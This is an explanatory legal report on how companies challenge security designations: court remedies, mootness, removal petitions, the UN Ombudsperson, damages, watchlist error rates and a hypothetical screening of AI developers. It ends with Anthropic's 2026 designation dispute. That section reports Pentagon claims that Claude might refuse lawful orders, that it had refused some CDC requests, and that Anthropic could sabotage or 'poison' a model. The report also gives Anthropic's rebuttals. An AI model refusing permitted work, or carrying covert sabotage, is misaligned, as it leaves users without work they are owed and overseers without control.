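A court that finds an agency's decision unlawful normally cancels it, which American lawyers call vacating it. The court can instead order the agency to redo the decision while the old one stays in force, which is called remand without vacatur. To choose between the two, judges usually weigh how serious the agency's mistake was against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause.

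Hesai, which makes laser sensors, received this remedy on 18 August 2026. After ruling for the company on the issue of notice, Garcia followed the two Iranian rulings, in which the court had cited foreign policy and national security as reasons not to cancel the designations. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a new list in June 2026. Garcia thought the new listing arguably weakened the security case for keeping the 2024 designation, but also made cancelling it less important, since Hesai would remain listed.

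There is a good argument for this remedy when a supplier really is dangerous, because cancelling its designation over a missing letter would let it sell to the government for months while officials repeated the procedure. But Garcia did not discuss what harm Hesai's sensors could do in the meantime. He also set no deadline, although the Iranian group had needed a second lawsuit to get an answer after its 2010 victory. The EU's Court of Justice was more careful in Kadi's first case, where it kept the freeze in place for no more than three months.

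Hesai had by then been listed for more than two and a half years. Xiaomi's removal from the Pentagon's list was under way within four months, and WuXi AppTec won its ruling about two months after the Pentagon listed it. Both companies challenged the evidence and won early relief. A company with a strong objection to the evidence has good reason to raise it immediately, because winning on notice alone may lead only to a second decision by the same officials.

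### A new list every year

Most lawsuits take longer than the year between one Section 1260H list and the next. DJI, a drone maker, sued in October 2024 over its January 2024 listing. The Pentagon listed it again in January 2025, so DJI amended its complaint that March. In June 2026, months after the appeal hearing, the Pentagon published a third list with new reasons for including DJI, among them that China's government had named it a "Single Champion".

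Federal courts in the United States must dismiss a case as moot once no ruling could give the claimant any effective relief. The Pentagon did not argue that its new list made DJI's case moot, but judges must check for themselves. The D.C. Circuit continued with the case for two reasons. Each yearly listing might do separate damage to DJI's reputation, so the January 2025 listing could still be causing harm. The Pentagon might also well list DJI again on the same grounds or without notice. The judges added that nobody had yet established whether the Pentagon's new reasons for listing DJI were true, or whether they would be enough by themselves.

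Four days later, Garcia applied the same reasoning to Hesai and remarked that the Pentagon might have again failed to give notice when it published the June list.

These rulings keep the government from ending a case just by reissuing the list, but the protection is limited. Both rulings depend on the facts in each record, and in DJI's case the court expressly left the parties free to argue mootness later. If the Pentagon gives notice before its next list and relies on entirely different evidence, it will have a much better argument that the old case is moot.

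Even a live case may concern reasons the agency no longer uses. DJI won its argument that no judge had examined the Pentagon's secret grounds for the January 2025 listing. If the trial court now rejects those grounds, DJI will still face the grounds published in June 2026. The People's Mojahedin had the same problem in Europe. The Council avoided the effect of two annulments by adopting a new decision before the court ruled on the old one. The group got a ruling on the decision then in force only when the court decided its last case in under five months.

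Officials can change their reasons in good faith. Congress told the Pentagon to use "the most recent information available", and ignoring new evidence would make the list worse. But if officials change their reasons every year and courts need two years to examine them, a company could stay listed indefinitely without a judge ruling on the current grounds.

### When the government removes a name during the lawsuit

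Officials can also try to end a lawsuit by giving the claimant what he wants. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents told him during a trip to Sudan that he was on the No Fly List, which bars people from flying to, from or within the United States. He said they offered to help take him off the list if he became an informant, and that he refused. He sued in 2013. The government removed him from the list in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss the case, submitting a statement that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information".

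In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat Yonas Fikre's lawsuit as moot after the government removed him from the No Fly List. Any defendant who stops the disputed conduct, including the government, must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. The government had declared that it would not relist Fikre based on the information it then had, but this left open whether it would relist him if he attended the same mosque or did something similar in future. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that the government need not always reveal classified information to meet this burden.

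Suppose the Pentagon lists an AI developer because of a Chinese investor and removes it during the lawsuit, saying only that current information no longer supports the listing. The developer could cite *Fikre* to keep the case going, because it still doesn't know whether taking money from a similar investor would put it back on the list. That ruling came eleven years after Fikre sued, and it only allowed his case to continue.

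Most companies would probably rather take the removal. According to AMEC (2024), the Pentagon listed AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking equipment, in January 2021, removed it on 3 June 2021, listed it again on 31 January 2024 and removed it again on 18 December 2024. AMEC credits the first removal to its own arguments, but President Biden replaced the order behind the earlier list that same day, so those arguments may have mattered less than AMEC suggests.

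AMEC's second removal followed a lawsuit it had filed in August 2024, as the headline of Bloomberg's *China's AMEC Dropped From Pentagon Blacklist After Suing US* (2024) indicates. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024) presents the removal as a determination by the Deputy Secretary. The timing suggests that the suit helped, as does the Pentagon's decision that autumn to rebuild its file on Hesai. AMEC was off the list in under eleven months, much sooner than a judgment would probably have come. But no court had ruled on the listing, and AMEC's relisting after its first removal shows that a removal may not last.

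### Asking the agency to reconsider

A company that cannot wait for a court can petition the body that listed it. Under the Treasury's rules, a sanctioned company may argue that the evidence was insufficient or that circumstances have changed, and may offer to remove a director or reorganise its ownership. It can ask for a meeting, which the Treasury may refuse. The Treasury must give a written decision, but the rules set no deadline, and the charity Al Haramain waited more than two years without an answer before it sued.

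The Treasury has moved faster when a company could remove the reason for the sanctions. In April 2018 it sanctioned Rusal, a large Russian aluminium producer, because the businessman Oleg Deripaska controlled Rusal through a parent company. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019, after Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in the parent below half and give up control.

Petitions for removal from the Entity List go to the committee that made the listing. The committee has also accepted corporate reform as grounds for removal. In February 2024 it listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, because its products were used for censorship and surveillance in Egypt. Sandvine changed its leadership and left, or began to leave, more than fifty countries, and the committee removed it from the list that October.

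Companies on the Section 1260H list have had less success. DJI petitioned the Pentagon after its first listing in October 2022, but the Pentagon rejected its petition and listed the company again. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* reports that the Pentagon removed six entities in an update that added at least 70. It also describes a new process for challenging a designation.

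These petitions work best for a company that has a real problem and can fix it. For example, an AI developer with a worrying shareholder can buy the shareholder out, but a developer that officials have confused with another company has no such concession to offer and must persuade them to admit a mistake. The Entity List committee must agree unanimously to remove a company, so a single department can block the correction.

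### The UN Ombudsperson

A United Nations Security Council committee maintains a sanctions list of people and groups associated with ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida. Since 2010, an Ombudsperson who is outside the committee and may not take instructions from any government has reviewed requests for removal from the list.

The Ombudsperson spends about six months collecting information from governments, then usually two to four months discussing it with the petitioner, preferably including an interview in person. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that the review covers whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, not whether the original decision was right. A petitioner can therefore succeed by showing either that the accusation was false or that he has since changed. Governments that want the listing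 to continue have to answer the petitioner's evidence and should go beyond the short summary of reasons that the committee published.

The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with a recommendation. If he recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep it or someone refers the case to the full Security Council. This is the opposite of the Entity List rule, because a single government cannot keep a name on the list just by withholding its vote in the committee.

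By 28 March 2025, the committee had decided 105 cases that went through the whole process, granting 72 petitions and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The UN notice *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* records another removal that June. The office publishes dates for recent cases but no typical duration. The five most recently decided cases in the two reports took 12.5 to 14 months from acceptance to decision, with a median of about 13.

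The UN Ombudsperson's two-thirds success rate and decisions in about a year may well be better than what an American company can expect in the United States. But the rate may be high partly because people with weak cases never apply, and the office has handled few companies. Individuals alone brought 104 of its first 112 cases. The Ombudsperson's independence is also fragile. The office reported that Ombudsperson Richard Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on budget approvals, and that a lack of travel money had forced him to postpone an interview. He announced his resignation in March 2025.

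The Ombudsperson can see some secret evidence under 22 standing arrangements with governments and one made for a single case. Since June 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the full report instead of only a summary. No comparable office reviews the American lists in this report's table of powers, so an AI developer on one of them must rely on the listing agency or the courts.

### Compensation

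A company that wins in the United States is unlikely to recover its losses from the government. The Administrative Procedure Act allows suits only for relief "other than money damages", so a court can cancel a designation but cannot use that law to compensate the company for lost sales. The company may recover its lawyers' fees if the government's position was not substantially justified, but only if it has a net worth of no more than $7 million and no more than 500 employees, which would exclude every large AI developer.

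EU courts can award damages but have done so sparingly. In 2011 the Council froze the assets of Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian maker of electrical equipment, alleging that it had supplied a secret nuclear site. The Council produced no evidence for this. In November 2014 the EU's General Court annulled the listing and awarded the company €50,000 for the harm to its reputation. It rejected a claim for millions of euros in lost business because the company had not proved that the listing caused the losses. The Court of Justice upheld both decisions on damages in *Safa Nicu Sepahan v Council* (2017).

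An AI developer would find it just as hard to prove that a designation caused its losses. Customers who leave after a designation rarely write down why, and a rival may have released a better model in the same month. A claimant would need evidence like Anthropic's record of inquiries from worried customers.

Bank Mellat probably did much better. After the UK Supreme Court quashed the order against it in 2013, the bank sued the Treasury for losses that it eventually put at about $1.6 billion. The two sides settled for a confidential amount in June 2019, shortly before trial and nearly ten years after the original order. Parliament has since made such claims much harder. Under current British sanctions law, a court can award damages for a wrongful designation only if officials acted in bad faith.

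### What one to three years means for an AI developer

DJI waited 22 months from filing its lawsuit to getting an appeal ruling, and Hesai waited 27. Neither case is over. One to three years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a challenge that goes through an appeal, though a slow agency can make it longer.

AI developers replace their models much faster than courts decide appeals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At one release every three months, a developer would release four to twelve models during a delay of one to three years. If officials designated the developer because of a flaw in one model, the court would probably rule on a model that is no longer sold. Evidence about who owns the company would go out of date more slowly.

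A long delay is disproportionately expensive for a growing business. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from government customers in the first year after its designation, and that these sales would double every year. A one-year exclusion would cost it $100 million in sales, while a three-year exclusion would cost $700 million, because it would also lose $200 million in the second year and $400 million in the third. The real loss could be smaller if the company sells its computing capacity to someone else, or larger if government customers rebuild their software around a competitor's model and don't come back.

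A developer on the Entity List would also fall behind in hardware. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips roughly once a year, so a three-year listing could keep the developer from buying about three generations, unless it finds another supplier or gets a licence. A judgment in its favour would let it buy new chips but would not restore the time it lost for training models.

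## How often do security lists name the wrong target?

Nobody knows what share of designated companies are listed by mistake. The best evidence comes from audits of the US terrorist watchlist and European court rulings on sanctions, which have identified many faulty entries but don't give a true error rate. If real threats are rare, even a fairly accurate screening process will name more harmless developers than dangerous ones.

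### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Officials who designate a company cannot check their decision the way doctors check a screening test against a biopsy, because they predict what the company might do and then try to stop it. If a listed chip distributor never smuggles anything, the listing may have prevented smuggling or may have been unnecessary.

A listing can be wrong because officials confused two companies, relied on a false fact, or kept a company listed after the facts changed. An auditor with access to the file can often detect these mistakes. But officials may draw a poor inference from true facts, for example that a state fund's small stake makes a developer dangerous, and two careful auditors could disagree about whether that inference is sound.

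Lawsuits give a skewed sample of listings. The Ninth Circuit noted in Al Haramain's case that very few of the Treasury's targets respond to it. Companies with strong cases are more likely to sue, which makes lists look less accurate than they are. But a small firm that officials listed by mistake may be unable to afford a lawyer, and its case then never appears in the figures.

Removals are no easier to interpret. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Rusal because the owner gave up control, and the State Department considered the People's Mojahedin's cooperation over a camp in Iraq when it removed the group from its list. Neither decision meant that the original designation was a mistake. About two-thirds of petitions to the UN Ombudsperson succeed, but the successful petitioners include people who had changed since the UN listed them.

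### Audits of the terrorist watchlist

The US government merged its terrorist watchlists in 2004. By the end of 2008 the combined list held more than 1.1 million identities, many of them aliases, for an estimated 400,000 people. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, compared the list with the case files of 216 terrorism investigations from the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis.

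They found that in 32 of the 216 investigations (15 per cent), the FBI had failed to nominate suspects whom its own policy required it to nominate. In a sample of 85 closed cases, it had wrongly left seven people on the list (8 per cent) and removed another 61 late, after an average of 60 days.

Older records were in worse condition. The FBI was the source of 68,669 identities on the list, and 35 per cent of them had case codes that were outdated or unrelated to terrorism. The auditors looked up the 101 people behind such records at the three offices. The FBI was still investigating, or could otherwise justify keeping, 39 of them. It removed 59, including two who were dead. The 59 had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed.

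The ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* treats the share of miscoded records as an error rate. This overstates the errors, because many of the people in those records belonged on the list under FBI policy. If the three offices were typical, about a fifth of the 68,669 identities belonged to people the FBI should have removed.

Even that estimate measures only whether agents followed FBI policy. Under that policy, the FBI generally nominated everyone it was investigating for international terrorism, including people in preliminary inquiries meant to find out whether they had any link to it. An innocent person under investigation therefore counted as a correct entry. An audit of an AI blacklist would have the same limitation if it checked only whether officials had completed the required steps.

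The FBI improved after the audit. A new audit in March 2014 found no missed nominations, according to Courthouse News, and Government Executive's *The FBI Has Built a Better Terrorist Watchlist* (2014) reported considerable progress in accuracy and timeliness. But the FBI still took an average of 78 days to remove cleared suspects from the list, according to The Washington Times (2014). In 2013, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that officials did not ensure that known or suspected terrorists in witness protection were added to the watchlist. Lists can therefore miss real threats while naming harmless people, and a government that corrects only one of these mistakes may make the other worse.

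### A scholar on the No Fly List

In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a watchlist form on Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. He ticked the boxes the opposite way from the instructions and accidentally put her on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January and held her for about two hours. The agent learned of his mistake eight years later, when he testified in her lawsuit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014).

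Officials quickly took Ibrahim off the No Fly List, but the State Department revoked her student visa the same month. One of its officials had written that there was "no practical way" to learn why the FBI was investigating each person in a stack of pending cases, which included hers. The office decided to treat the existence of an investigation as reason enough. In 2006 the government concluded that Ibrahim did not meet its own standard of reasonable suspicion, yet she still could not return to the United States when her case came to trial in December 2013. At trial, government lawyers conceded that she was not a threat.

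Judge William Alsup compared a false watchlist entry to a bad credit report that never goes away, because agencies copy entries from one database to another. He ordered the government to find and correct every copy of the mistake and to confirm under oath that it had done so. He also found the existing complaints procedure inadequate. After about a year, officials wrote to Ibrahim that they had corrected her records "where" a correction was warranted, but they didn't say whether they had found an error.

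Alsup refused to require advance notice for everyone nominated to a watchlist, reasoning that it would help terrorists plan attacks. That argument is weaker for a list the Pentagon publishes, such as the Section 1260H list. His order to trace the copies would suit company lists well. Banks, state governments and foreign ministries may copy a designation, and a developer removed from the original list could still lose business because of those copies.

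### Redress for people who cannot fly

Ibrahim's case was unusually easy because the government admitted its mistake. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen people who had been unable to board flights challenged the same kind of complaints procedure, but the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the No Fly List and gave them no reasons. Judge Anna Brown of the federal district court in Oregon held that the procedure violated due process. The risk of error was high because officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list people, and people who did not know the accusation could not correct it.

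That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. It did not explain whether it had listed them by mistake or had removed them earlier for some other reason, so seven of thirteen is not a 54 per cent error rate. The case does show how little a secret list burdens the officials who run it, since they left seven people unable to plan a flight for years when they could have settled the question in one sentence.

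Under the revised procedure, American citizens and permanent residents who cannot board a flight can learn whether they are on the list. They can then ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons, where officials can safely provide one, and reply in writing. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld this procedure for four original claimants still on the list. These claimants had asked for all the reasons and evidence, and for a live hearing where they could question witnesses. The court applied Mathews balancing and held that the government's interest in protecting its secrets justified refusing these requests.

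In *Kashem*, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the four men were dangerous, because it held that any challenge to the grounds for listing them had to start in an appeals court instead of the trial court. The case is therefore good authority that a summary and a written reply can satisfy the Constitution, but it does not show how many mistakes these procedures catch.

### How often European courts annul sanctions

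The best figures on court challenges come from Europe. *Foreign Affairs in Court* (Chachko, 2018) examined 204 decisions that the EU's General Court issued between July 2009 and March 2017 on sanctions against people and companies linked to Iran and Syria. First-time challengers won on due process grounds in 73 per cent of cases.

Chachko also found that the EU's Council reimposed about two-thirds of the annulled sanctions and let the rest lapse. If those proportions also hold for first-time challengers, roughly a quarter of them won and stayed off the list. Chachko suggests that the Council dropped sanctions it did not consider essential. Some of the dropped sanctions were probably mistakes, but diplomacy may account for others, since the EU lifted many sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal.

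Michael Bishop, a lawyer for the Council of the European Union, told Britain's House of Lords EU Justice Sub-Committee that when the Council lost sanctions cases, it was usually because its reasons were too vague or it could not substantiate them (*The Legality of EU Sanctions*, 2016). He said it had lost twice as many cases as it won between 2012 and 2014. In 2015 it won 30 and lost 15. Better case files probably explain much of this improvement, but they do not always make the list more accurate.

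The Council also changed its criteria. It first listed many Iranian companies for helping with nuclear proliferation, which was hard to prove. In 2012 it added support for Iran's government as a separate ground, and Bishop said most relistings relied on it. A company could therefore be innocent of the original accusation and still qualify to stay on the list.

The annulment rate also depends on how willing judges are to draw inferences. Bishop described two Belarusian businessmen whose cases came before the same judges six months apart. The Council's reasoning was much the same in both cases, but it won one and lost the other. In the case it won, the judges accepted that nobody could do business on such a scale in a country like Belarus without the regime's approval. In the case it lost, they refused to presume that the man had won public contracts through the regime's favour.

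Some listings are clearly mistaken. Maya Lester, a barrister who represents people on sanctions lists, told the committee that the EU had put one of her clients on its Syria list because his name happened to be Assad. He was receiving serious threats. She said that in such cases the Council sends a standard letter after six months saying the matter is under review.

The EU's sanctions on Russia since 2022 show that officials who list people in a hurry may lack the evidence to justify it. Clara Portela, a political scientist at the University of Valencia, told Euronews (2024) that the EU did not have the capacity to gather evidence on hundreds of people. In 2025 the General Court annulled the listing of the businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy because the Council had relied on executive posts he had held a year before its decisions (Euronews, 2025). In May 2026 the court annulled Mikhail Gutseriev's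 relisting under the EU's Belarus sanctions, the second time it had annulled a relisting of him, according to Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev's February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026).

But PISM's *Russian Elites Challenge EU Sanctions* (2024) found that only a few of the early challenges to the Russia sanctions had succeeded by February 2024, with most still pending. Two years later, the Court of Justice rejected appeals by five more businesspeople (Lester, *EU Court of Justice rejects 5 appeals of sanctioned Russian businesspeople*, 2026). Applying Chachko's 73 per cent to these cases, let alone to AI companies, would be a mistake.

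There have been too few lawsuits over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies to estimate how often it names the wrong company. Trial judges ruled against the listings of Xiaomi, Luokung and WuXi AppTec, but companies that choose to sue may not be typical of those on the list.

### A hypothetical list of AI developers

Suppose officials screen 1,000 AI developers, 10 of which are real threats. The screening catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless developers. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good test.

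Officials would list 9 of the 10 threats, but also about 50 (5 per cent) of the 990 harmless developers. Only 9 of the roughly 59 listings, or 15 per cent, would be correct. Mistakes would outnumber correct listings because there are 99 harmless developers for every threat.

Now suppose each developer gets a hearing before its listing becomes final. The hearings clear 80 per cent of the harmless developers and mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the threats. On average, about 10 harmless developers and 8.6 threats remain listed, so 46 per cent of the listings are correct.

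A short formula gives the same result. The odds that a listing is correct equal the odds that a developer is a threat before screening, multiplied by the screening's catch rate and divided by its false alarm rate:

(10 / 990) × (0.90 / 0.05) = 0.18

Odds of 0.18 to 1 that a listing is correct equal a probability of 15 per cent. The hearing keeps 95 per cent of the correct listings and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. The odds that a remaining listing is correct are therefore 0.86 to 1, a probability of 46 per cent.

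The benefit of the hearing depends heavily on how common threats are. The table keeps every other assumption the same.

| Real threats per 1,000 developers | Correct listings without a hearing | Correct listings with a hearing | Harmless developers cleared for each threat released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 888 |
| 10 | 15% | 46% | 88 |
| 100 | 67% | 90% | 8 |
| 500 | 95% | 99% | 0.9 |

When half of the developers are threats, the hearing improves the list by only four percentage points and clears slightly more threats than harmless developers. Officials might be in this position if they examine only companies with known ties to a hostile intelligence service. If they screen every company with a Chinese investor, they are probably much closer to the top of the table.

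A hearing also adds little if the target cannot answer the evidence. Suppose the case rests on a secret intercept, and the hearing clears 10 per cent of the harmless developers listed and 5 per cent of the threats. With 10 threats per 1,000 developers, the share of correct listings rises from 15 to just 16 per cent. Giving the target a useful summary of the intercept could matter more than holding the hearing.

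### Is the hearing worth its cost?

Making a list more accurate can do more harm than good, because a released threat may do far more damage than a wrongful listing. In the example with 10 threats, a hearing before the listing spares about 40 harmless developers. But it also releases an average of 0.45 threats, gives the 8.6 threats that are still listed more time to do harm, and takes up officials' time in 59 cases.

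Suppose that a wrongful listing costs $100 million, that each listed threat does $50 million of damage during the delay, and that each hearing costs the government $1 million. Hearings would then prevent about $4 billion in losses from wrongful listings and cost about $490 million in delay and administration. The hearings would be worthwhile unless a released threat did more than about $7.7 billion of damage.

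With 500 threats per 1,000, however, holding hearings first saves $2 billion in wrongful listings, but the delay alone costs more than $21 billion. In that case, officials should list companies first and hear them soon afterwards. This avoids the damage from delay, but harmless developers still lose the customers who leave immediately.

The delay does far less harm when officials can first cut off a model's access to government systems than when the target is a smuggler who can keep shipping chips in the meantime.

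Some possible harms from AI are so large that they could dominate this calculation. A sabotaged model in a weapons system might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and even a small chance of releasing its developer would then outweigh many wrongful listings. But the same reasoning would justify listing almost any developer on almost any suspicion. It also overstates the harm from a release, since officials can keep watching the company, decline to buy its model and list it later on better evidence. The calculation should therefore count only the additional damage the company could do in the meantime.

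For AI developers, nearly every number in this calculation is unknown:

- **The share of real threats** depends on which developers officials choose to examine and on what counts as a threat.
- **The accuracy of the screening** is unknown because nobody can compare the results with a true answer.
- **The effect of a hearing** depends on whether the developer knows the facts in dispute, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon claimed that it could tamper with deployed models.
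- **The cost of a wrongful listing** is the least obscure, since companies can document lost contracts.
- **The damage from delay or release** is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on attacks that may never happen.

Governments could narrow some of these gaps without revealing secrets by having auditors with security clearances re-examine a random sample of listings, including those of companies that never sued, and publish how many had factual errors. Such an audit would measure false and outdated facts much better than lawsuits do, but it could not determine how many of the listed companies would have done harm.

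## Why did two courts disagree about the designation of Anthropic?

The two courts applied different laws to different orders, which explains much of their disagreement. The different laws do not explain why the courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had a good reason to act before hearing from Anthropic. The company won in California in August 2026 and lost in Washington four weeks later. As a result, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic, while other federal agencies can use its products.

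### From a contract dispute to two designations

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's contract terms for Claude banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

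In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The two sides exchanged draft contract language for months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

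At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February |
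| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from dealing with the company |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael completes a four-page risk memorandum |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under Sections 3252 and 4713 |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice |
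| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspends the 27 February orders and the Section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation |
| June | The Pentagon reaffirms its decision; the D.C. Circuit joins a second petition by Anthropic to the first |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
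| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The social media posts of 27 February went much further than the formal decisions. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and the lawyers refused to agree to a court order against it.

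For most of the year, Anthropic was therefore only partly excluded from government work. Lin's March order let other agencies keep using Claude but did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. After the April order in Washington, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, also wrote the memorandum that was the only risk analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the Pentagon would be relying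 on a black box that a "hostile party" controlled.

The memorandum then explained why officials had come to see Anthropic as hostile. It said the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, argued its case in the press during private talks, questioned the use of its technology in an active operation, and asked for "an approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later said the last point referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering to relax a rule, but a commander would understandably not want to have to call a software company during a battle.

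The Pentagon's case is stronger without the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles about avoiding harm and respecting values such as privacy. Officials can read a contract's bans on certain uses, but they cannot tell by inspecting Claude how it will apply these principles in an untested situation. Claude might refuse a lawful order in wartime, when replacing it would be slow and dangerous. It had already refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

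This argument impressed two of the three judges in Washington. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon would still have a valid concern even without the kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

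The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well announce new red lines. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but says officials face too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

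The Pentagon also argued that it wasn't enough to stop buying Claude, because contractors build Claude into their own products and Anthropic's models could still reach Pentagon systems that way. It said its ordinary purchasing powers did not deal well enough with this risk.

The weak point in this reasoning is that every large AI model is hard to predict. In the California case, the Pentagon conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box model. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its restrictions openly and argued about them. Another developer could train similar restrictions into its model without disclosing them, which would be worse for the Pentagon.

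### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's main evidence was a description of how the Pentagon installs Claude. Anthropic hands over a finished model that does not change by itself afterward. The company cannot see what military users ask the model, alter it, or shut it down. It also cannot send small updates, as the maker of an ordinary program would, and instead has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same thing in its opening brief, as Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

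The Pentagon did not dispute any of this in California. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to change or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim in another declaration and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and tests it on the intended tasks.

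These facts rebut the charge of remote sabotage almost completely. They are weaker against the concern about unwanted refusals, since a model that never changes will keep any tendency to refuse that it learned in training, and testers could miss it. On that point, Anthropic had to rely on the history of its work with the government. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem once it learned of it. In the Pentagon's version, the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Amodei also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the military operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned.

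Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, also argued in Washington that a government can stop doing business with a supplier it distrusts. This would be less intrusive than a designation, and both statutes allow a designation only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### Judge Lin's ruling on Section 3252

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts such as hacking, which are quite different from a supplier openly refusing a contract term. When Congress passed the law in 2010, a Senate committee was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

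The Pentagon argued that a supplier as hostile as Anthropic might later turn to sabotage. Lin accepted that courts should defer to such predictions, but found nothing in the record to support this one. Anthropic had negotiated politely for months and offered to help the Pentagon replace it. She reasoned that if arguing with the Pentagon were enough to make a company a potential saboteur, the limits Congress put in the statute would mean nothing.

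She also found that the Pentagon had skipped several steps:

- **Less intrusive measures:** Hegseth stated that none were reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any.
- **Notice to Congress:** Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of such measures.
- **Risk assessment:** Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment that the Pentagon's regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

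The government said Michael's office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation. But the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. The official whom Michael replaced would have had no contract to negotiate with the company, so the missing assessment was a substantive problem.

On due process, Lin first asked whether Anthropic had lost something the Constitution protects. She applied the stigma-plus rule and relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had officially labelled Anthropic an adversary, which damaged its reputation, and the orders had taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company at the time.

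Anthropic had known since 24 February that it might be designated, but it had heard only that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms. It learned about the supposed backdoors after it sued, when the government produced the memorandum. Lin called the belief in backdoors a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that the company could easily have cleared up.

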